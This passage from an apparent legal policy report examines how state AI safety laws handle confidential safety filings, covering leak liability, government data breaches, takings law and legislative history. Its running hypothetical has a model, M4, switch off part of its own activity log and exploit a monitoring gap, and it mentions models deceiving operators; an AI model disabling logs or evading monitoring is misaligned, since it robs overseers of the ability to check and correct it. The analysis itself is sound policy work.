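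Merrowby could argue instead that Cal OES failed to take "all necessary precautions". California allows some claims against an agency that breaches a mandatory duty, but the courts require the duty to be specific and to leave little room for judgment. In *Haggis v. City of Los Angeles* (2000), the California Supreme Court said the law must require a particular act, not merely permit it. SB 53 does not list any precautions, so Cal OES would have a strong defense. Merrowby would have a much better case if the law required Cal OES to encrypt every summary. A company must also file a claim with the state before suing, usually within six months or a year depending on the injury, and it could miss that deadline if nobody tells it about the theft.

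New York and Illinois send most such claims to special courts. New York's courts protect agencies from liability for many discretionary decisions, which may include the choice of security measures. Illinois caps most awards for wrongs of this kind at $2 million, though a method that makes a frontier model a third cheaper to train could be worth hundreds of times as much. Merrowby might also seek compensation for a taking, which raises separate constitutional questions.

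### Suing whoever uses or publishes the report

The intruder is liable but may be anonymous or live abroad, so Merrowby may do better to sue a competitor that uses the stolen method. A company that uses a trade secret it knows, or should know, to be stolen can owe damages even if it had no part in the theft. Merrowby would have to show that the method came from its own summary, which could be difficult because the competitor might claim to have discovered the idea independently.

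The First Amendment gives newspapers strong protection. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio host was not liable for broadcasting an illegally recorded telephone call about a labor dispute, because the subject was of public concern and the host had taken no part in the recording. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Court protected a newspaper that had printed a crime victim's name after the police released it by mistake. A newspaper that received Merrowby's summary from a careless records officer could rely on both cases to print the passage about the activity log.

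The training method is different, because Merrowby might persuade a court that it can order someone to stop publishing it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a judge could, in principle, order a man to stop posting code for unlocking DVDs, because the code was technical information of little public concern. But when the case returned to the lower court, the industry group lost its order because the code had already spread so widely online that it was probably no longer secret. Merrowby might face the same problem if its method had already spread.

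The monitoring gap falls somewhere between the two. Voters could reasonably want to know that Merrowby could not fully monitor its own model, while the exact location of the unmonitored files would mainly interest an attacker. Many editors would probably report the gap and withhold the location, but an anonymous website might publish both.

### Three government breaches

The closest precedent for a theft of AI safety reports is a 2024 intrusion at CISA. From January 23 to 26, an intruder had access to the agency's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held information from facilities with dangerous chemicals. In a letter to affected participants, CISA (2024) said that the intruder might have seen facilities' vulnerability assessments and site security plans, along with user accounts and information submitted for screening staff. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied any data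 out.

The intruder got in through a flaw in a remote-access product made by Ivanti, only days after CISA had published an alert about the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Personal and Chemical Facility Information Potentially Accessed in CISA Hack*. Two systems went offline as a result, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. More than 100,000 people may have needed to be notified, according to BeyondMachines' *CISA reports a breach of their Chemical Security Assessment Tool* (2024).

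CISA's letter was dated June 20, almost five months after the intrusion. For Merrowby, a delay that long would last well beyond the repair planned for June. The program behind the tool had also expired in July 2023, as CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft* pointed out, so the files the program had required were still in the system six months later.

On June 27, 2022, California's Department of Justice exposed confidential data without any intrusion when it launched an online dashboard of firearms statistics. The public could download the underlying data, which included the names, birthdays and addresses of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons. People downloaded it, in full or in part, about 2,734 times.

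The department hired the law firm Morrison & Foerster to investigate. In its *Report of Investigative Findings and Recommendations* (Cohen, Michael and Wong, 2022), the firm concluded that the exposure was unintentional and blamed poor training, a lack of technical expertise, weak procedures and inadequate supervision. According to CalMatters' *How did confidential gun permit data get leaked* (2022), a data analyst had repeatedly insisted that users could not reach the personal data. Staff took the site down, then put it back up with the data still accessible. MeriTalk reported that the department accepted the firm's recommendations, which included hiring a chief information security officer.

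The department is led by the Attorney General, who receives covered employee reports under SB 53 and can subpoena AI companies' internal records. The 2022 breach shows that a strict confidentiality rule is not enough if staff do not understand the software they use. The department promised to fix the problems, so the breach does not show that its security is still poor.

Nevada suffered a much broader attack in 2025. According to the state's own review, an employee looking for a system administration tool in May downloaded a malicious copy from a fake website. The attackers stayed in the network until August 24, when they launched ransomware, software that locks data so that its owner will pay to get it back. The attack affected more than 60 state agencies. Nevada refused to pay, and recovery took 28 days. The attackers had accessed more than 26,000 files, though investigators did not confirm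 that any were taken out of the network. The attackers had also erased some event logs that would have helped trace their movements.

An AI office with excellent security of its own could still be exposed to an attack like the one on Nevada if it shares a network or passwords with dozens of other agencies.

### Safeguards and their cost to oversight

Shorter filings give a thief less to steal. Merrowby could report that its monitoring has a gap without saying that the gap involves shared files, but officials could then no longer judge how serious the gap was. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, already objects that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". Cutting the summaries further would make officials even more dependent on the company's word. It makes more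 sense to cut details that officials do not need, such as the outline of the training method.

Officials could read the full details at Merrowby's offices and leave without a copy. An intruder at the agency would then find little of value, and officials might see far more than a two-page summary contains. But they would need time and money to travel, and Merrowby would know what had interested them. If they could not take notes, the next analyst would have to start again, and the Attorney General would find it harder to prove later that the company had changed its account. A good compromise would let officials take notes on how serious the problem is without copying the technical instructions.

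Encryption interferes very little with oversight. Cal OES calls its portal "secure" but does not describe how it protects files after they arrive, which matters more than protecting the upload. CISA had encrypted the chemical facilities' data and said the intruder did not have access to the keys, which may have prevented a far worse outcome. Encryption does not stop an authorized official from leaking a file, or an intruder from reading it with that official's stolen password. It could also slow the response to an emergency at night if very few people hold the keys.

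Access logs, which record who opened each file and when, are better suited to catching leaks. If only six people had opened Merrowby's summary before it appeared in a newspaper, investigators could start with those six. Nevada's experience suggests that an agency should store a copy of the logs where an intruder on the main network cannot erase it. The logs could discourage some analysts from opening files they ought to read, but this effect should be small because the law already limits access to people with a reason to see the files.

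**Prompt deletion** would have removed the chemical facilities' files before the intruder arrived, but it may weaken oversight the most. Officials need the old summaries to check whether Merrowby's monitoring has improved over two years, and an Attorney General needs them to investigate whether the company misled the state. None of the three AI laws clearly requires Merrowby to keep its own copies, since the five-year rule covers text that it redacts from published documents. State records rules may also prevent an agency from destroying files early.

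Deleting only selected passages would avoid most of this loss. Cal OES has little reason to keep the outline of the training method once an analyst has read the summary, but the account of the activity log could remain useful for years. Before the monitoring gap is repaired, the agency could move the passage giving its location to offline storage and keep it there as evidence, since that information will be less dangerous after the repair.

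## Can trade secret rights limit what a state may demand or publish?

A state can almost certainly make a developer file trade secrets confidentially, but publishing them is riskier. If a statute promised secrecy when the developer filed, publication may be a taking, and the state may have to pay for the secrets' lost value. Repealing the promise later would probably not remove that risk for reports already filed. But these rules protect only the competitive advantage a secret gives its owner. They would help Merrowby protect its training method, but not the admission that M4 switched off part of its activity log.

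### When a secret counts as property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the rule to the states. The clause requires the government to pay for a taking but does not usually prevent it.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticides, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets that state law treats as property. Publishing a trade secret permanently ends the owner's right to it. Unlike seized goods, the secret cannot be given back, because the state cannot make a developer's competitors forget, for example, a cheaper way to train a model.

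Courts use two tests for takings. A few government acts are automatically takings, such as physically seizing property or destroying all the economic value of a piece of land. For most other acts, judges weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): whether the act upset reasonable expectations that the owner relied on when investing, how much value it destroyed, and what kind of act it was. Judges disagree about which test applies when the government publishes a trade secret. The automatic test favors companies, since publication can destroy a secret's entire value. Under the three-factor test, a company may lose if it should have known that publication was possible.

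AI developers have more reason than most companies to bring such claims. Musser (2026) points out in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secret law is often their only legal protection. Copyright probably does not cover a model's weights, because they are produced by a mathematical process and have no human author. Patents suit only some advances in AI. Much of the progress comes from better data and know-how, which a company can protect only through secrecy.

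The clause mainly covers a government's deliberate acts and their almost inevitable results. If a hacker stole Merrowby's summary from Cal OES, the company would therefore have trouble showing that the theft was a taking, however careless the agency had been.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

A company must register a pesticide with the federal government before selling it. The application includes the formula and extensive health, safety and environmental data, which can be expensive to produce. Monsanto objected to rules that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish the company's data and use them to approve competitors' products. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the Supreme Court divided the data by filing date.

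**Before October 1972**, the pesticide law did not mention disclosure. The Court held that releasing data filed in this period would not be a taking. The Trade Secrets Act already made unauthorized disclosure a crime, but the Court did not consider it a promise to the companies that filed data. Pesticides had long been a matter of public concern and regulation, so the Court reasoned that Monsanto should have realized the government might one day decide to publish the data. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed and thought that publishing these data would be a taking.

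**From 1972 to 1978**, the law prohibited the EPA from publishing data that a company had marked as trade secrets. The Court called this an "explicit assurance of confidentiality". Monsanto relied on that assurance when it submitted its data, so the Constitution protected its reasonable expectation that the EPA would honor it. If the EPA published the data anyway, or used them to help a competitor in ways the law of that period prohibited, it could owe compensation.

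After 1978, the law allowed the EPA to publish all health, safety and environmental data, even trade secrets, though it still protected information such as manufacturing processes. Monsanto knew these terms before it filed its data, and it received a valuable benefit in return, the right to sell its product. A company that thought its data were worth more than access to the American market could keep them secret by selling its pesticide only abroad. The Court held that publishing data filed on these terms was not a taking.

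The company filed similar data in all three periods and wanted them kept secret each time, but the law in force on the day of filing differed. The second period matters most for AI safety reports, because the 1978 amendments also allowed disclosure of data that companies had filed under the earlier promise. Congress could end that promise, but it had to compensate companies if it cancelled the expectations the promise had already created.

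The Court did not strike down the pesticide law. Congress had set up arbitration to decide how much one company should pay another for using its data. Monsanto had to go through arbitration and seek any remaining compensation from the government before it could claim that it had not been paid.

### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the ingredients in each brand, in order of amount. The state could publish a list whenever disclosure "could reduce risks to public health". Companies guarded the lists closely because a competitor could use them to imitate a popular cigarette. They sued before the state had published any lists.

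A federal trial judge ruled for the companies. A divided panel of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, reversed that ruling. The court then reheard the case and sided with the companies in December 2002, in Torruella's opinion in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly*. Public Citizen's *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* records that the consumer group and 13 public health organizations had supported the law.

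Three judges heard the final round, and each wrote separately. Judge Juan Torruella used the three-factor test. He found that the companies had reasonably expected their recipes to stay secret, that publication would destroy the recipes' value, and that the law was poorly suited to protecting health, since the state could publish an entire recipe if doing so might help. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*, a summary on a site that tracks tobacco litigation, adds as another reason that Massachusetts had offered the companies no substantial benefit in return for their secrets, only permission to keep selling a legal product.

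Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but thought the case much simpler. He reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because its owner can exclude others, so a law that makes it public takes the whole property, and the court need not weigh other factors. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) noted that Judge Kermit Lipez's dissent applied the same three-factor test as Torruella's opinion but reached the opposite result. The companies won by two votes to one, but no single rationale had a majority, which makes the decision easier for another court to set aside.

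According to Musser, it is also the only case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The Massachusetts law had no procedure for paying the companies. A state that included one could be in a stronger position, because a court has less reason to block publication if the company can be paid afterward.

### Drug prices in Oregon

The outcome was the opposite for Oregon's 2018 law on drug prices. If a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price has risen by 10 percent or more in a year, the manufacturer must send the state details of its costs, profits and reasons for the increase. The state must post the reports online but leave out trade secrets, unless "the public interest" requires it to publish them.

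By May 2020, companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, and the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, put the total above 10,500 by the end of 2023. Oregon had not published any of them, but PhRMA sued, arguing that any use of the public interest exception would be a taking. A federal trial judge agreed in 2024.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Oregon, reversed that decision on August 26, 2025. In her opinion in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Andrew R. Stolfi* (2025), Judge Lucy Koh accepted that the secrets were property but found that none of the three factors supported PhRMA. On expectations, she reasoned that drug companies had worked under heavy regulation since 1906, Oregon law had allowed disclosure of trade secrets in the public interest for decades, and the 2018 law warned companies before they filed. She found Oregon's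 law "materially indistinguishable" from the pesticide law after 1978.

On lost value, Koh reasoned that the state might publish only part of a secret and leave much of its value intact. On the third factor, Koh reasoned that such regulation looked more like an ordinary adjustment of economic burdens than a seizure, and that in some cases the public's interest would clearly outweigh the company's.

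PhRMA had objected that being allowed to sell a legal product is not a government benefit. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) gave the objection some support. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as payment for the 47 percent of the crop that growers had to hand over. Koh thought drugs were closer to pesticides than to raisins, and noted that the Court in *Horne* had treated laws requiring companies to disclose the hazards of dangerous products differently.

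The ruling is limited because PhRMA brought a facial challenge, which attacks the law as a whole rather than a particular release. PhRMA therefore had to show that every possible publication would be a taking. A manufacturer whose most valuable secret appeared on the state's website could still sue over that release. Judge Carlos Bea agreed with the result on the property question, but on the narrower ground that Oregon's old public interest exception made it unreasonable to expect absolute secrecy there. A state without such an exception could not rely on that reasoning.

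Massachusetts and Oregon had both given officials discretion to publish, and neither state had used it. But a cigarette recipe is a single secret that publication would ruin, whereas Oregon's reports contain many separate figures of varying value. Massachusetts officials needed only to think that disclosure could reduce a risk, while Oregon officials had to find that the public interest required it. Some of the difference between the rulings also comes from the judges' disagreement, as Koh regarded access to a state's market as compensation for a secret and Torruella did not.

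In February 2026, PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. Its petition, PhRMA (2026), says the Ninth Circuit ruled that drugmakers "can never assert takings claims" over their secrets. That overstates the decision, which was about a facial challenge. One of the petition's two questions, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation of secrecy. On June 22, the justices asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favors free markets, wrote that the Court eventually hears about 70 to 75 percent of the cases where it does this. A ruling for PhRMA could make publishing trade secrets much harder in California.

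### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

Only one of these disputes involves AI, and it concerns a different California law, AB 2013. That law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, including where the data came from and whether copyright covers them. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no clause that lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

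In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court in California to stop the Attorney General from enforcing the law. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI claims that it invests heavily in finding good data, that its choice of data gives it an advantage, and that forcing it to reveal that choice would take its trade secrets without payment. The company argued that forced disclosure was an automatic taking and that it was also a taking under the three-factor test. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) knew of no one who had won a trade secret case with the first theory. Judge Selya had accepted it in the tobacco case, but no other judge joined his opinion.

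Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. According to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, he accepted that a collection of training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had described its own secrets too generally. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". The order did not end the lawsuit or decide that the law is constitutional. Bernal judged the property claim on "the Complaint as pled", as quoted in *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), so a complaint with stronger evidence might do better.

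To prove that a summary would reveal a trade secret, a company has to explain the secret, at least to the judge. It can ask to do so under seal, but vague statements about how competitive the industry is will probably not be enough.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The two sides were still filing briefs in the summer. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the case, compared the required summary to an ingredient label. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, given what happened to Massachusetts, but a label with broad categories reveals much less than a list of every additive in order. The group's brief argued only about free speech, and the appeal may well turn on that question and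 leave the property claim undecided.

In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI also urged the Supreme Court to hear the Oregon case, seeking to remove the precedent against it. It complained that California had answered xAI's own lawsuit by arguing that an AI company "should have expected" more regulation. xAI argued that if this were enough, no trade secret would be safe, because any industry can expect to be regulated some day. This is a fair criticism of the broadest reading of the Ninth Circuit's decision, but it has less force where a specific law warned the company before it filed.

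### Demanding, publishing and repealing

The table applies these cases to two passages of Merrowby's April 2027 summary: the outline of its cheaper training method and the account of M4's activity log. It shows whether each act by California would likely be a taking.

| What California does | Training method | Activity log |
|---|---|---|
| Demands a confidential filing | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
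| Publishes the filing while SB 53's secrecy rules are in force | Probably | Almost certainly not |
| Repeals those rules, then publishes the April 2027 summary | Probably | Almost certainly not |
| Repeals those rules, then publishes a summary filed later | Probably not under the Ninth Circuit's approach | Almost certainly not |

**Demanding the filing.** A secret keeps its value when a few officials read it under a duty to protect it. Merrowby can still use the method and keep it from competitors. None of the three appeals decisions treated a demand for confidential information as a taking in itself. In the Oregon case, PhRMA used the Takings Clause only against publication. It challenged the duty to report on free speech grounds and lost, with Bea dissenting in part.

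One exception comes from the pesticide case, where the EPA could owe compensation for using data as well as for publishing them. If Cal OES gave Merrowby's training method to a state university that was building its own model, Merrowby would lose part of its lead to a competitor even though the method had not been published. SB 53 does not mention this kind of use.

California's law resembles the pesticide law in force from 1972 to 1978, at least for internal-use risk summaries, because it requires officials to limit access to them. If Cal OES posted the training method online, Merrowby could argue that it had relied on that duty when it filed. The state's best reply would be that California's law never states that officials "shall not disclose" the information, while the pesticide law effectively did. But a duty to restrict access would mean little if officials could publish the summaries.

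Incident reports have less protection because SB 53 leaves officials free to release them. Their position is closer to that of data submitted under the pesticide law before 1972, when companies had no promise of confidentiality to rely on. Merrowby could cite the promise on Cal OES's website, but the Supreme Court relied on an assurance in the statute, and an agency's web page is a much weaker basis for a constitutional claim. Merrowby would be safest leaving the training method out of its incident reports.

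Because California has immunity in federal court, Merrowby would probably have to seek compensation in a California state court. Judges there do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's interpretation of the federal Constitution, and the state constitution separately requires payment for property taken or damaged for public use. Neither the First Circuit's decision nor the Ninth's binds any state or federal court in New York or Illinois, so a judge in those states could follow either one.

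If the California Legislature repealed both the exemption and the duty to restrict access in 2029, the repeal alone would not make any report public. Cal OES could still use the ordinary trade secret exemption, so a taking could occur only if officials chose to release a particular report or a court ordered them to.

If the state released the April 2027 summary in full, the pesticide case would favor Merrowby, because the law on the day of filing controls. The state could argue that even in 2027 no one could be sure of secrecy in California, since the state's trade secret privilege has long had an exception for fraud and injustice. Bea relied on a similar background rule in Oregon. But SB 53's exemption has no such exception, and Merrowby could reasonably have assumed that the newer and more specific law applied.

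If Merrowby filed a summary after the repeal, it would know the terms in advance, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests it would have a weak claim or none. But AI differs from drugs and pesticides in two ways that help Merrowby. First, governments had regulated drugs for more than a century before Oregon passed its law, while the first state law on frontier AI dates from 2025. This argument will weaken as state AI laws age.

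The second difference is that California gives the company little in exchange for the information. Monsanto received a registration, and a drug company that disliked Oregon's terms could stop selling the drug there. California issues no license for frontier models, and M4 is not for sale. Merrowby could not avoid the filing by keeping M4 from California customers, because the duty comes from training and using large models, not from selling a particular one. A judge who followed Torruella would ask what the company had received in return for its method, and the state would have little to point to. Musser notes that scholars disagree about whether a state can avoid this problem by declining to promise secrecy. Some think it can, while others argue that a government may not require a company to give up its property as a condition of doing business.

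A legislature could avoid most of these disputes by applying the repeal only to future filings, or by letting companies redact trade secrets from old ones before release. It could also set up arbitration to value any secret the state did publish, as Congress did for pesticides. Musser considers a compensation procedure perhaps the most important safeguard, because it makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law. Even so, if Merrowby's method cut hundreds of millions of dollars from the cost of training a model, California might owe a very large sum for publishing one paragraph of interest to few voters.

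### Can a company own the fact that its model is dangerous?

Secrecy is easier to justify for a training method than for much of what the public would want from a safety report, such as whether a model deceived its operators, whether a safeguard failed, or whether a model can help someone make a virus. Advocates of disclosure answer the property argument by saying that a company has no right to hide a danger to other people, even one it discovered itself.

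Courts have long supported this reply. In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), a syrup maker objected to a Kansas rule that made it print its ingredients on the label. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer's right to keep its methods secret is subject to the state's power to require a fair description of the product. Koh relied on that case and added that expectations of secrecy may be "particularly diminished" for health and safety information, because governments have often required companies to disclose it.

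In a footnote to the pesticide opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If published data let a competitor improve its own product, the owner has lost that advantage and may have a claim. If the data show that the pesticide has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the lost sales are not a taking of a trade secret, because they result from customers learning what the product is worth to them.

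The passage about M4's activity log is in the second category. Publishing it might frighten Merrowby's customers and lower its share price, but would not teach a competitor how to build a better model. The score on M4's virus test is harder to classify, because publishing it could cause both kinds of loss. Merrowby could claim compensation only for what competitors gained by learning how far ahead it was, and would have to separate that from the harm done by public alarm. A state could weaken the claim further by publishing a range, such as "more capable than a graduate student", instead of the score.

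This distinction also explains much of the tobacco case, which would otherwise be the best authority against the reply. Massachusetts lost even though it wanted to protect health, but it had claimed the power to publish entire recipes, including the flavorings that made one brand taste different from another. A list of only the harmful ingredients would have given smokers most of the useful information while revealing much less to competitors.

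Disclosure advocates can still take their argument too far, because an official could label almost any technical detail a safety finding, and explaining how a model evaded its monitoring may reveal how the company built it. Musser suggests that two old exceptions, for emergencies and for public health, might justify some disclosure of safety testing without compensation, but says only litigation can settle this. The exceptions would apply more clearly to a warning that a model was helping someone spread a disease than to routine publication of every developer's test methods.

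The Constitution restricts publication more than collection. The difference is large for a valuable method filed under a statutory promise of confidentiality. It is small for findings about danger, and a state that keeps those findings secret is mostly choosing to do so.

The Takings Clause gives Merrowby the least protection for the location of its monitoring gap, because that location has almost no value to a competitor. If California published it and someone broke in, Merrowby's losses would come from the break-in, not from a competitor's use of a secret. Unless the passage also revealed valuable monitoring software, Merrowby would have to rely on the statute and officials' good sense to prevent publication.

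## Have worries about disclosure already narrowed what states ask for?

Worries about disclosure probably helped narrow what Illinois officials may read, but the evidence for California and New York is much weaker. Earlier bills in all three states would have let officials read a company's safety plan or audit report almost in full, but none of the enacted laws does. In New York, the governor replaced the bill with a version of California's law, which gave officials no such right. In California, business groups warned that state files could leak, but the law kept the filing they were worried about.

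### What officials could have read

The table shows only which company documents state officials had a right to read in full. It leaves out incident reports and internal-use risk summaries because a company writes those for the state and decides how much to put in them. A "safety protocol" is roughly what the enacted laws call a frontier AI framework.

| Text | Document officials could read | What the company could remove first |
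|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Safety protocol | Nothing |
| California SB 53, signed in September 2025 | None | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025 | Safety protocol and audit report | Nothing |
| RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 | Safety protocol | Only what federal law required |
| RAISE Act, amended in March 2026 | None | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315, text of May 11, 2026 | Audit report | Only what federal law required |
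| Illinois SB 315, text of May 19, 2026, and as enacted | Audit report, but not in full | Trade secrets and details affecting security or safety, among others |

California first sought broad access. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required developers to let the Attorney General read their unredacted safety protocols. A California Assembly committee analysis, also titled *SB 1047*, proposed outside audits from 2028 as well. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The next year its author, state senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which gives officials no such access. The California Legislature's mid-2025 version of SB 53 would still have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who can sue developers, but the final law sends them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

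New York's RAISE Act was at first much like SB 1047. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) let the Attorney General read the unredacted protocol and an outside auditor's unredacted report. The version that passed in June, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped the audit but gave the state's homeland security division the same access to the protocol as the Attorney General. A company could redact the copy it gave them "only to the extent required by federal law". This exception might have covered classified information but would not have covered Merrowby's training method, since federal law does not generally require a company to hide its own trade secrets from a state.

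Two law firms described the June version differently. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) refers to a protocol that companies could redact before publishing it and sending it to officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says companies had to make unredacted versions available. The bill contains both clauses, so Merrowby would have sent officials a redacted copy automatically and shown them a nearly complete one if they asked. Davis Wright Tremaine also lists an annual audit, which was in the March version but not the June one.

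Even with this access, officials could have studied how Merrowby planned to test M4 without learning how M4 performed. The June bill required developers to keep their test results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, but it gave officials no right to read the results.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text in December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, came nine months after the June text passed. It greatly reduced the June text's broad access by removing the right to read the protocol, though it added the summaries of internal-use risk. It also exempted the state's new files from the Freedom of Information Law, which neither of the 2025 texts had done.

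Illinois made a similar change in eight days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, let the emergency agency and the Attorney General read the annual audit report with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law", the same wording as New York's June bill. A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, let the company make the same redactions in the officials' copy as in the public one, and the final act kept that wording. If an auditor described exactly how M4 could get around Merrowby's monitoring, officials could have read the description under the first amendment, but the final act lets Merrowby black it out.

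### The reasons people gave

The plainest warning about leaks came from three business groups in California: CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In September 2025 they opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it further. The Legislature printed much of their letter in its floor analysis. They wrote that Cal OES would have to protect the internal-use summaries from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors", and that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe". They also thought it better to require no trade secrets or cybersecurity information than to make companies justify their redactions.

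For support, the groups cited the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025 by a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The report advised that "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities should be disclosed carefully", with advance notice to those who could fix them. The groups called this a warning "against this level of disclosure". The passage gives little support to that reading, because it is about what to tell the public and when, while SB 53 sends the summaries confidentially to a state agency. The passage also says that general details about risks can be made public without undermining security.

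Lawmakers had already made concessions. The floor analysis lists 13 recent amendments, one of which is clearly connected to secrecy. That amendment removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and had companies send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead, so the state would still get some of the information withheld from the public. Another amendment dropped the audits planned from 2030, which would have given the Attorney General only a high-level summary.

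According to a committee analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The analysis doesn't match each concern to a change, and several amendments have no obvious link to secrecy. For example, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

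In September, business groups were still citing secrecy to oppose two requirements, but both became law. Large developers must send the state regular summaries, and companies must justify their redactions. CCIA repeated its complaint about redactions in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), after Newsom had signed the bill.

None of this explains why SB 53 left out the Attorney General's access to unredacted protocols. A California Senate press release said companies would disclose their protocols "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". Protecting intellectual property is a reason to keep passages from the public, but SB 1047 also kept trade secrets from the public and still let the Attorney General read them.

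In New York, the stated objections to the RAISE Act were mostly about burden. Governor Hochul wrote in her approval message that the June bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). In a joint letter, a group of organizations complained of "unworkable burdens on technology developers" (R Street Institute, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). In a separate letter, CCIA (2025) objected to making developers liable for what other people did with their models. The AI Alliance feared a "reporting and compliance bureaucracy" that would distract companies from finding and reducing risks.

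The sponsors do not seem to have made officials' right to read the protocol a priority either. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported what each side gained and lost in the negotiations. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, more detailed safety plans and a dedicated office. They lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on computing costs instead of revenue. The article does not mention the right to read the protocol.

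The most direct evidence that concerns about disclosure changed a bill comes from Illinois. Capitol News Illinois reported that later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, the AI company Anthropic and the state's emergency agency. The changes included "protocols for protecting proprietary information". This phrase probably refers to the security rules that a company may impose on its auditor. But the May 19 amendment both introduced those rules and reduced officials' access, with nearly the same justification for each. The two changes probably had the same motive, though Capitol News Illinois did not say who had asked for which change.

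### Testing other explanations

Cost explains why California and New York dropped audits better than it explains why officials lost access to company documents. Advocates had pushed for audits in both states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but only Illinois enacted them. CCIA argued that an audit requirement would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". Showing an official a document that the company must keep anyway costs almost nothing. In Illinois, the company still pays for the full audit, so the May 19 change saved it almost no money.

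Secrecy is a more likely motive for the redaction clause than fear of penalties. A company might want to keep an audit report from officials because it could lead to a fine, but the act does not let a company redact a finding just because it is incriminating. Fear of penalties may still have influenced other parts of the amendment, which also softened the auditor's task from listing "identified instances of noncompliance" to describing "material deviations".

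The threat of a veto gave both governors a great deal of power over the final texts. According to CCIA, Newsom rejected SB 1047 because it was too broad and did not focus properly on risk. CCIA opposed much of this legislation, so its account may be selective, but Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was certainly narrower. The floor analysis calls it "a very light-touch approach". City & State New York reported that Hochul at first treated her rewrite of New York's bill as a best offer. The veto threat explains why the sponsors had to make concessions, but not why those concessions included officials' access.

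Copying California is enough to explain why New York has no right to read unredacted protocols. Hochul's opening proposal was nearly identical to SB 53, which contains no such right. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Disclosure fears could still have had an indirect effect if they shaped the California law. City & State New York reported that AI developers had obtained significant changes to that law, but did not report that access to protocols was one of them. Copying cannot explain the May 19 change in Illinois, because neither California nor New York had an audit report whose rules Illinois could copy.

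The timing makes federal pressure a weak explanation for any narrowing of state requirements. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, so the order may have made a common approach with California more attractive. But Governor Newsom had already signed California's SB 53 in September, and Illinois adopted the strictest audit rules of the three states five months after the order. Hochul also criticized the federal government's position when she announced the deal on the RAISE Act.

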